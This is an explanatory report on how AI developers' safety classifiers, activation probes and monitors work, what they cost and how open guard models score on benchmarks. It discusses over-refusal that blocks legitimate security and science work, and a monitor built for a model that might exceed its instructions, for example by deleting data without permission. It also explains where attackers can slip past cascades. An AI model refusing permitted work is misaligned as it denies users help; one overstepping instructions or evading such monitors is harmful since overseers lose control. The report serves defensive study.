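Here w is the list of weights, b is a learned constant, and z_t is the logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number. Anthropic's probe uses states from every layer of the main model because probes with fewer layers performed worse.

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. A probe on the 27B model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4B model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

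A probe that reacted to individual tokens would raise too many false alarms, since a single odd word can produce a high score. During training, the team therefore averaged the logits over a window of 16 tokens:

average_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose the latest token has a logit of 8 and each of the 15 before it has a logit of −4. The latest token alone would imply a 99.97% chance of harm, but the average logit is −3.25, which implies only about 4%. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 2 instead, the probability would be 88%. Averaging therefore gives steady evidence more influence than a single spike. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it only has to store one number between tokens.

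The team also fixed the problem of harmless openings. It weighted the penalty at each position by exp(average_t), divided by the sum of these values over the whole exchange. Positions with low scores now count for little, so the probe can score the shared first sentence as harmless even when a poison recipe follows. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty, which suits a system that checks answers as they appear, because one false alarm is enough to cut the user off.

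### The finished system and its costs

In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe still contributes to the final decision because its mistakes differ from the classifier's. In tests on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is one reason not to rely on it alone.

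The saving comes from a first stage that uses almost no compute. The formula then gives a total of about 0 + 0.055 = 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is about an eightfold reduction, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the reduction is about 40-fold.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Production traffic refused |
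|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, estimates that the finished system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. It also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The separate classifiers in the table are a later version of the 2025 design with a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the fall relative to them is about a third. The finished system refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the first cascade. Its main advantages over those two were lower cost and, in Anthropic's red-teaming, greater resistance to attack.

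The post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. The measurement came from a "shadow deployment", which usually means a system scores real traffic without acting on its decisions. If Anthropic's trial worked this way, it would not have shown how users respond to being blocked, for example by rewording a harmless request until it passes.

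A cascade also gives attackers a new target, because the better classifier never receives an exchange that gets past the first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned about this in their earlier work on probes. They had not tested those probes against deliberate attempts to fool them.

### Google's probes

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind researchers developed probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings shaped the ones Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of running the service. The probes in their study check only the user's prompt.

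Prompts about cyberattacks are hard for any classifier to judge because a security engineer testing a company's network may send almost the same prompt as a criminal preparing to break into it. Both prompts also resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common.

The team's main problem was that probes which worked on short prompts often failed on long ones, where a harmful passage might be only a small part of the text. For example, if 50 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.97. A probe that averages over the whole prompt would therefore pass it, while one that takes the highest score, 5, would flag it.

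The researchers built a design called MultiMax on this principle. It has several learned detectors, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one gives to any token:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

where y_j is a processed version of the main model's internal state at token j, and v_h is the list of weights for head h. The risk is that a long harmless prompt contains more tokens and so has more chances of producing one misleadingly high score. The probe that the team eventually selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and then uses the highest. Like Anthropic's average over 16 tokens, this makes a single odd token less likely to cause a false alarm.

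Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on long prompts, though simpler, cost more than ten times as much and gave similar results.

Google's cascade has two thresholds, while Anthropic's has one. Google's probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model classifies only the prompts in between. In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear an exchange on its own, but any exchange that scores above the threshold goes to the second classifier. Google's system avoids a second check on obvious attacks, but the language model can't correct the probe's errors on prompts that score outside the middle range.

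A cascade of this kind made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The earlier formula implies that the language model handled only about 2% of prompts. The error measure gives extra weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, so a company more concerned about missed attacks might get a different result. The researchers acknowledge that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the probe.

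### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI describes its safeguards in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, gives the fullest account of the current design. The models' strictest safeguards apply to biological and chemical weapons and to cyberattacks.

In biology, OpenAI trains the models' own refusals separately from its classifiers, to make it less likely that both fail on the same prompt.

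A two-stage monitor then checks every conversation. First, a fast classifier identifies the topic. If the conversation involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, a "safety reasoner" similar to gpt-oss-safeguard classifies the answer under OpenAI's taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

OpenAI's first stage tests for topic, so a student's question about how viruses spread would probably reach the second stage, whereas Anthropic's probe should clear it. OpenAI therefore presumably sends more harmless traffic to its expensive second stage. But to avoid that closer check, an attacker has to disguise the whole subject of the conversation, not just its harmful purpose.

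For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which serve the same purpose as Anthropic's and Google's probes. If the model's internal states suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another check runs. The answer resumes if the check finds no harm, so a false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because internal states differ between models.

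OpenAI tested the monitor on a deliberately difficult set of real and synthetic conversations. Recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so the monitor missed almost one in five of the harmful cyber cases. Its recall is probably higher on more obvious cases. OpenAI's results table doesn't include a false positive rate, so readers can't tell how much harmless work the monitor blocked to achieve this recall. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the safeguards hinder legitimate users. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

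OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage monitor and activation classifiers, with several additions. OpenAI considers Astra capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, so it also had to guard against harmful actions that no user had requested. A new monitor checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data without permission. In serious cases, the monitor can pause or end the task.

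This monitor runs alongside the task, so Astra may complete a harmful action before the monitor responds. OpenAI leaves the monitor out of one of its older programming interfaces, and for some requests through another, the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the task automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for this monitoring but gives no figure.

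### Safeguards that follow the account

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, so OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations. For Astra, it gave its monitors more context on high-risk users and trained the model to apply a stricter refusal rule to their accounts. Under that rule, Astra refuses most "dual-use" cyber requests (those that could serve either attack or defence), though ordinary users could get help with them.

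Before cutting off a risky account, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand, monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, or restrict its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each of them so that OpenAI can single out one end user.

These measures make an imperfect classifier more useful. Suppose an attacker needs answers to five harmful cyber questions, and the monitor has an 80.6% chance of catching each one. If the chances were independent, all five would get through about once in 3,600 attempts, and each question caught would give OpenAI another reason to investigate the account. In practice they are not independent, because a universal jailbreak that works on the first question will probably work on the others too. The account may then never attract attention.

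OpenAI has a rapid-response team that works around the clock to reproduce newly reported jailbreaks, fix the weaknesses and test the system again. OpenAI also searches for harmful activity after conversations have taken place, and can then disrupt the people behind it.

Account-level checks can also penalise honest users. Someone who tests software for security flaws may trigger the monitor every working day. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool and offers verified users access under looser restrictions. In OpenAI's tests under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a program to prove that a security flaw was real. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders, it completed 92%. The standard safeguards therefore block much useful work along with the attacks. OpenAI also offers Daybreak Red, which gives authorised researchers access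 to models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

### What the developers have not disclosed

Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of a safeguard would help people defeat it. Sharma and colleagues leave out parts of their method for this reason. OpenAI's system cards summarise an internal Safeguards Report that contains further details, including some that attackers could use.

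Commercial secrecy also limits what developers disclose about costs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues could not publish the true costs of their probes because these would reveal the design of Anthropic's models, so they used illustrative figures. Anthropic's later cost comparisons are more informative, but they give one system's cost only as a fraction of another's.

Nearly all the figures in this section come from the companies that built the safeguards, and each company chose a different measure, so readers cannot use them to rank the three systems. Anthropic reports the share of real traffic that its classifiers refuse, OpenAI reports recall on difficult examples, and Google reports a weighted error rate on test sets.

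One exception is a test of OpenAI's models by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which measured both kinds of error. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that it failed to answer rose from about 1% to nearly 5%. SecureBio counted both evasive answers and outright blocks as refusals, so the results reflect the whole system and not only the classifiers.

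## Accuracy on standard test sets

Researchers usually compare guard models by running them on public sets of labeled prompts and answers. Three recent comparisons cover most of the guard models described above. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard ranked 13th of 14 in one and tied for first in another. The reason for this difference matters to deployers who choose a guard model from a published ranking.

### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 prompts

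Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts. They took the prompts from four public datasets and kept those that fitted one or more of eight kinds of harm, including violence, threats, harassment and profanity.

| Dataset | Contents | Prompts kept | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | requests that a model should refuse | 103 | 103 |
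| StrongREJECT | requests that a model should refuse | 154 | 154 |
| BeaverTails | questions and answers with labels from people | 11,553 | 11,553 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | sentences from the web with toxicity scores | 67,521 | 31,583 |

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the material and every harmless example. Its labels come from Perspective, an automatic tool that scores text for toxicity, threats, profanity and similar qualities. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5.

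The models were ranked by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content. The 4B version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came first, catching 84% of the harmful content. Llama Guard 4 caught 33%, and the 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. Only MetaHateBERT, a small classifier trained to detect hate speech, did worse.

Ranking by recall rewards models that flag too much. A program that flagged every prompt would come first. Because about 55% of the prompts are harmful, it would also have an F1 of 0.71, which is higher than eight of the 14 models achieved.

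Harsh and colleagues also conclude that larger guard models are no safer than small ones. They describe the relationship between size and recall as inverse, but the correlation they report is weakly positive (0.21) and, with only 14 models, indistinguishable from zero. The two largest models tested, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, are also among the three lowest scorers, so an error in running either one would distort this finding too.

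### False alarms in the same study

The paper's charts split each model's results into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which is enough to calculate the false positive rates that the paper doesn't list. Harmless prompts make up 45.3% of all prompts and Qwen3Guard's false positives make up 20.9%, so it flagged 20.9 / 45.3 = 46% of the harmless prompts. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the rate is 9.3 / 45.3 = 21%.

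The second figure is probably wrong, because it conflicts with the paper's main results table. Recall and precision also determine the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (harmful items / harmless items)

For gpt-oss-safeguard, the table gives a recall of 24.86% and a precision of 80.68%. With 43,393 harmful and 35,938 safe examples in the test data, those figures imply a false positive rate of 7.2%, or about 2,580 false alarms. The table's accuracy figure and the separate results for RealToxicityPrompts both imply the same number. The chart shows a higher false positive rate, which would imply a precision of only 59%. For Qwen3Guard, the table and the chart both give a false positive rate of 46%.

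The rates below come from the results table and this formula.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 77.3% | 31.2% | 0.76 |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% | 33.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 6.9% | 0.61 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.59 |
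| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 11.0% | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.38 |

Qwen3Guard ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. They acknowledge that it would otherwise have ranked tenth.

The lenient setting also allows a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard, because both then have a false positive rate of about 7%. At that rate, Qwen3Guard caught 47% of the harmful prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. Much of the original gap of 59 percentage points therefore comes from Qwen3Guard flagging borderline text, but a difference in strictness cannot explain the remaining 22 points.

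### Mistral AI's comparison

Mistral AI tested Shieldstral against ten other guard models, all of them open. The text comparison used 13 benchmarks, two of them multilingual, that cover users' prompts and AI systems' answers. *Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 84.9% for both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard 20b. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives averages of 84.0% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 83.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, 69.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 54.7% for ShieldGemma 9B.

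Only 1.6 points separate the top four, so a different choice of benchmarks could easily change their order. The tie for first place also hides large differences on particular sets. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral AI's model card, shows Shieldstral leading by 87.2% to 75.2% on answers from Aegis v2, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. On prompts from RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in 28 languages, gpt-oss-safeguard leads by 83.9% to 70.3%. Mistral AI also reports that gpt-oss-safeguard scored 78.5% and Shieldstral 55.5% on Indonesian prompts, which would matter more to a deployer with users in Indonesia.

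Mistral AI, which was testing its own product, says in its announcement that it kept all the test examples out of Shieldstral's training data. That would rule out simple memorization, but a developer can still gain an advantage by tuning a model on similar material. For instance, Mistral AI used a separate part of Aegis v2 to check how best to blend Shieldstral's final parameters, and a model tuned this way can pick up the annotators' labelling habits. OpenAI's model may have had a similar advantage on the moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, where it beat Shieldstral by 84.0% to 81.4%.

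Llama Guard 4's average is low, but its scores vary widely between test sets. It scored 97.9% on HarmBench's prompts, ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard, but only 51.0% on ToxicChat, the set of real user prompts. It seems to recognize blunt requests for something dangerous much better than the rude or sexual messages people send to chatbots.

### Why gpt-oss-safeguard scored so differently

The two teams ran the same 20b model. The model's poor result in Harsh and colleagues' study might be due to the labels, the mix of datasets, and the policy that the team gave it.

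The labels are noisy. More than half of the texts from RealToxicityPrompts scored between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the line between harmless and harmful. Each sentence in the dataset is split into a prompt and its continuation, and Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of the two. A prompt that scored 0.2 would count as harmful if its continuation scored 0.9, because the average would be 0.55. Yet the team describes its test as covering prompts only, which suggests that the guard models received just the first half of each sentence. If so, a model would be marked down for correctly passing a harmless prompt that had a harmful continuation.

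Harsh and colleagues repeated their analysis with the line at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which provides a partial test of this explanation. gpt-oss-safeguard came 13th every time. With the line at 0.7, only strongly toxic sentences count as harmful, and an average that high requires both halves to score above 0.4. The published figures imply that gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 27% of these sentences, compared with 20% of those above 0.5, so clearer labels helped a little, but the model still missed most of the strongly toxic text.

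The mix of datasets affects the scores more than the ranking. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench and 83% of those from StrongREJECT, but these two sets make up only 0.3% of the test. If each of the four datasets counted equally, its recall would rise from 25% to 55%. The other models would improve too, so gpt-oss-safeguard would climb only from 13th place to 11th. Qwen3Guard would drop from first to sixth, because it caught just 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts while several competitors caught them all.

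The remaining possible explanations are the policy and the other settings. gpt-oss-safeguard's score depends on the rules the tester writes, while Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard use their own categories in every test. If the data were the cause, all three models should do much worse in Harsh and colleagues' study than on similar data in Mistral AI's, whereas only gpt-oss-safeguard should do so if the policy were the cause.

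Harsh and colleagues and Mistral AI both used HarmBench and BeaverTails. Mistral AI also used RTP-LX, a human-labeled dataset derived from RealToxicityPrompts, but not RealToxicityPrompts itself. The table gives the F1 score from Harsh and colleagues' study first, then the score from Mistral AI's.

| Data | gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 89% → 95% | 96% → 98% | 100% → 99% |
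| BeaverTails | 53% → 84% | 77% → 70% | 97% → 86% |
| RealToxicityPrompts → RTP-LX prompts | 31% → 84% | 33% → 44% | 69% → 67% |

The scores of Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard differ by at most 11 points between the studies, while gpt-oss-safeguard's differ by about 30 points on BeaverTails and more than 50 on the toxic text. The tests don't match exactly. Mistral AI tested BeaverTails' answers as well as its questions and used a larger Qwen3Guard, and the share of harmful text varies between datasets, which by itself changes F1. But most of these differences would affect every model, and only gpt-oss-safeguard's scores changed this much.

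The policy is therefore the most likely cause. Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a separate policy for each category of harm. If their software checked each text only against the policy for its assigned category, the model had a narrower task than the other classifiers, which could flag a text for any reason. For example, Perspective might score an abusive sentence highest for "threat" even though the sentence only insults someone. Under a policy about threats, gpt-oss-safeguard should not flag it, but Qwen3Guard could flag it as abuse and be marked correct.

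The profanity results also suggest a problem with the policy or the software around the model. gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 9% of the profane texts. EthicalEye, a classifier with 270 million parameters, caught 92%, and IBM's Granite Guardian caught 83%, so the texts the models received must usually have contained offensive words. A capable language model with a clear rule against swearing should not miss nine cases out of ten, so either the rule set a high threshold or something went wrong in applying it.

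OpenAI and Mistral AI got almost the same scores for the 20b model, though they presumably wrote different policies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives an F1 of 79.9% on ToxicChat, with a short policy that OpenAI wrote by hand, and Mistral AI measured 79.8%. On the 2022 moderation dataset, OpenAI measured 82.9% and Mistral AI 84.0%.

Reasoning effort may also have contributed. Mistral AI set it to high, while Harsh and colleagues used default settings. They didn't test the two explanations separately, which would require rerunning the same prompts with a broad policy and with more reasoning. Without those tests, the 25% recall is weak evidence of what gpt-oss-safeguard can do, though it is better evidence of what can happen when a deployer writes an unsuitable policy and installs the model without testing it.

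### From test sets to live traffic

A false positive rate of 46% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged, because the first is the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged and the second is the share of all traffic flagged.

Test sets differ from live traffic mainly in their harmless examples. In Harsh and colleagues' test, 79% of the "harmless" texts had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, so most were borderline cases that some moderators would remove. Live traffic consists largely of requests to fix code, draft emails and explain homework, which contain little that a classifier would flag.

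Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of a chatbot's traffic resembles the borderline texts, and that Qwen3Guard flags 46% of that traffic and 0.1% of everything else. With the same settings, it would flag about 0.56% of all traffic (0.01 × 46% + 0.99 × 0.1%).

The classifiers also detect different harms. Anthropic's is meant to detect help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, a subject that hardly ever comes up in ordinary conversation, while Qwen3Guard covers a wide range of harms, including sexual content and abuse, which come up often. A fair comparison would need the same traffic, the same definition of harm and similar recall.

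A closed safeguard's flag rate can also rise steeply when the traffic changes. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, passed 8% to 9% of tasks to a weaker model because of its safety filters. One medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work so often involves the word "nuclear". These reports suggest that an average flag rate over all traffic can be a poor estimate of the rate for a customer who works in a sensitive field. They don't show that Anthropic's classifiers got worse, because the 0.05% figure came from different filters.

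Deployers of open guard models can avoid some of this uncertainty by running a model silently on a sample of their own traffic and having people check a few hundred of the flagged messages to estimate precision.

### What the tests include from the closed side

Mistral AI and Harsh et al. tested only models that anyone can download. The comparison by Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA also included the closed classifier behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint. OpenAI derived the classifier from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, according to mozilla.ai's *openai moderation*.

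Each classifier received 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from a test set released with WildGuard, and the 450 in XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. The overall score is the average of the three F1 scores, so each XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. The test did not cover the classification of model answers.

NVIDIA had a stake in the outcome, since the models tested included several versions of its Nemotron guard models. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published the text it gave each model. It concludes that no guard model is best for every product, because some catch more harm while others block fewer harmless prompts.

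Scores also depend heavily on the policy the model is given. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis wrote and published one broad policy that bans, among other things, help with crime, threats, hate and the exposure of private information. It allows everything else and gives a romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content. The model would lose points for following this policy on a dataset whose annotators counted all sexual content as toxic. The moderation endpoint can also lose points for a mismatch, because a tester cannot change its categories to fit the dataset.

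Scores collected by Wizwand, a website that gathers published benchmark results, suggest that the endpoint has no general advantage over open guard models. Wizwand's *Binary safety classification on Nemotron Query* gives it an F1 of 57 on users' prompts, compared with 83 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 81 for Qwen3Guard and 68 for Llama Guard 4. On AI systems' answers, *Binary safety classification on Nemotron Response* gives the endpoint 57 again, compared with 69 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 58 for Llama Guard 4. These figures deserve caution because both lists rank the same newcomer, ML-Guard, first, so they may come from its developers' own tests. The endpoint's fixed categories may also fit the dataset's labels badly.

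OpenAI itself has published a more revealing comparison, between gpt-oss-safeguard and its internal Safety Reasoner. On the public datasets the two are almost level:

| Test | gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | gpt-oss-safeguard 120b | Safety Reasoner (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 moderation dataset, F1 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| ToxicChat, F1 | 79.9% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI's internal test, accuracy under several policies | 43.6% | 46.3% | 52.2% |

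The internal test is much harder because the classifier receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if its verdict is right under every one. A classifier that judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right for only 44% of texts. On this test Safety Reasoner leads the 20b model by almost nine points and the 120b model by six, a difference that would not have been visible on the public datasets. Outsiders cannot check the result because OpenAI chose the policies and the labels, but the company had little reason to make its open release look worse than it is.

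Open guard models therefore perform well compared with the closed classifiers in these tests, especially the free moderation endpoint. But the tests compare single classifiers and leave out the activation probes, account reviews and repeated checks that frontier developers add. None includes the safeguards around Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 Astra. Most of the prompts are also plain requests or offensive remarks, and guard models can do much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

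Harsh and colleagues removed prompts about terrorism, weapons and cybercrime from their datasets because they class these topics as security, not safety. Their study therefore leaves out much of what frontier developers' strictest safeguards are built to stop, which is a further obstacle to comparison.

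## Which harms each kind covers

Most open guard models cover a wide range of harms and define each one briefly. The best-documented closed safeguards cover only a few harms, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but cover them in much greater detail.

### Breadth and depth

| Classifier | Who can run it | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | anyone | 4 categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | anyone | 14 categories |
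| Nemotron guard models (NVIDIA) | anyone | 23 categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral | anyone | whatever the deployer's policy or question describes |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI, for any developer with an account | 13 categories |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Google's probes | Google | help with cyberattacks |
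| OpenAI's two-stage monitor | OpenAI | biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |

A longer list of harm categories doesn't necessarily cover more harms, because developers can divide the same harms more or less finely. For example, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 hazard categories in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 safety dataset, but those categories have subcategories.

The number of categories is also a poor measure of how detailed they are. Llama Guard 4 puts all weapons that could kill large numbers of people in one category. BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio, divides biology alone into three sets. The first contains information that could help cause a catastrophe, which a model should refuse to give to general users. The second contains research methods that could be misused but that verified scientists need. The third contains harmless biology and has 24 themes, ten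 of them deliberately close to the dangerous topics.

A classifier needs this much detail because nearly all questions about viruses and toxins are legitimate. Anthropic's constitution lists allowed chemistry for the same reason. A deployer could copy a detailed taxonomy into gpt-oss-safeguard's policy, but the model would still need enough biological knowledge to apply it.

Frontier developers concentrate on these subjects because their own risk assessments focus on them. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High" risk in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind rated Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for such weapons but still took precautions.

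Open guard models are more useful against cyberattacks than against biological threats. Llama Guard 4, for example, covers hacking and abuse of code interpreters. But a guard model that processes only the text cannot distinguish a criminal's request from one by a company's security team. A deployer who wanted to give approved defenders more access, as OpenAI does, would have to build a system for verifying them.

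### Languages and images

A harm category is of little use in a language the classifier handles badly. Llama Guard 4 supports text in eight languages. OpenAI reports that the latest update of its moderation model improved accuracy across forty languages, though the model may still be inaccurate in some of them. Less is known about the strictest closed safeguards. Anthropic includes translations in its training data, but Marshall and colleagues did not test other languages when they measured how well Claude, GPT and Gemini refuse dangerous biology questions.

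Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma 2, Shieldstral and OpenAI's moderation endpoint accept images, but gpt-oss-safeguard does not, so a deployer using it needs another model to apply a policy on violent photographs.

Images of child sexual abuse are particularly hard for open developers to cover. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, so a developer cannot simply collect examples to train a classifier. OpenAI trained and tested its image classifier through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main American reporting system for such material. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), this partnership gave the company access to restricted data from past cases.

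Platforms can find known images by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of images investigators have already verified. A new image has no fingerprint on file, but OpenAI's classifier, announced on 16 November 2026, looks for visual signs of abuse instead. It returns a score that helps reviewers decide which images to examine first and indicates whether AI may have generated the image, according to Kumari in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

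OpenAI offers this classifier free through its programming interface, but only to organisations it has vetted. Those with early access include the Tech Coalition, an industry group, and ROOST, which promotes open safety tools, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Law enforcement agencies can also get access, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*. OpenAI requires people to review the results and will not provide the tool to individual developers who lack training in reviewing such material. A hobbyist who runs an open image generator is therefore excluded, and a small company would need both OpenAI's approval and trained reviewers.

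OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to alternatives from Google and from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which both offer classifiers for new images.

OpenAI estimates that its classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that in a test on images from live services, reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags as new abuse material. The two figures are consistent. If the existing tool flagged 100 images and 37 showed abuse, the new one would flag 52, and its precision would be 71% if it found the same 37. UA.News reports the 48% as a reduction in false flags, but in this example false flags would fall from 63 to 15, or by about three-quarters.

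The classifier's recall varies much more across racial groups. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, it detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups OpenAI reported. Other classifier providers don't publish comparable figures, so a platform cannot check whether switching to one of them would help.

The score is also only one part of OpenAI's own safeguards. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to obtain such material, OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours. If the user tries again, OpenAI may close the account or contact the police. An organisation that calls the image classifier has to arrange its own enforcement.

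### What AI agents do

An AI agent can delete files, send emails and run programs, so it can cause damage without writing anything hateful or violent. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, released a family of open guard models for this problem in July 2026. The technical report, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), divides the risks into seven domains. Five concern requests to the agent:

- prompt injection and jailbreaks
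- malicious code and cyberattacks
- theft of sensitive information
- dangerous operations and misuse of tools
- excessive use of computing resources

The other two concern the agent's output. One covers hazardous content, such as destructive commands, and the other covers leaked passwords or keys. The seven domains contain 185 more specific variants. The team deliberately left out pornography, violence and drugs, so a deployer who wants to block those needs another classifier.

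SingGuard-NSFA comes in four sizes, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and has two modes. In the slower mode, it writes an analysis before giving a verdict. In the faster one, it processes the text once and passes its internal state at the last token to several small classifiers, called heads, each covering one domain. This takes about 50 milliseconds. To cover a new risk, a deployer can train another head without changing the rest of the model. Increasing the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 added 9 milliseconds.

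The same method works on other guard models. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that adding the team's heads to Llama Guard 3 raised the F1 score on requests to agents by 17.6 points. A fixed taxonomy is therefore easier to extend than it looks, if the deployer has enough labelled examples of the new harm.

All four SingGuard models scored at least 94% F1 on the team's own benchmarks, 6 to 12 points ahead of the best competitor. The team built its training data and these benchmarks around the same taxonomy, which gives its models an advantage. The largest model scored 91.3% on a third benchmark, a fairer test with 3,435 prompts adapted from five public datasets. About two-thirds of those prompts are attacks, so a program that flagged every prompt would score about 81%.

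These benchmarks cover 133 languages, but most of them thinly. The third benchmark began as 562 English prompts. The team machine-translated all of them into Chinese, and each one into one of eleven other widely spoken languages. The remaining 120 languages have an average of about 15 prompts each, too few to tell whether the model works well in any one of them.

SingGuard-NSFA's coverage is limited mainly because it judges one message at a time. An instruction to clear out a folder may be harmless or disastrous depending on where it is carried out, and a classifier given only the instruction can't distinguish the two cases. The team compared its taxonomy with lists of risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The taxonomy covers eight of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, but only eight of 17 threats specific to agents. Many of the missing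 threats involve several agents working together or the design of the whole system.

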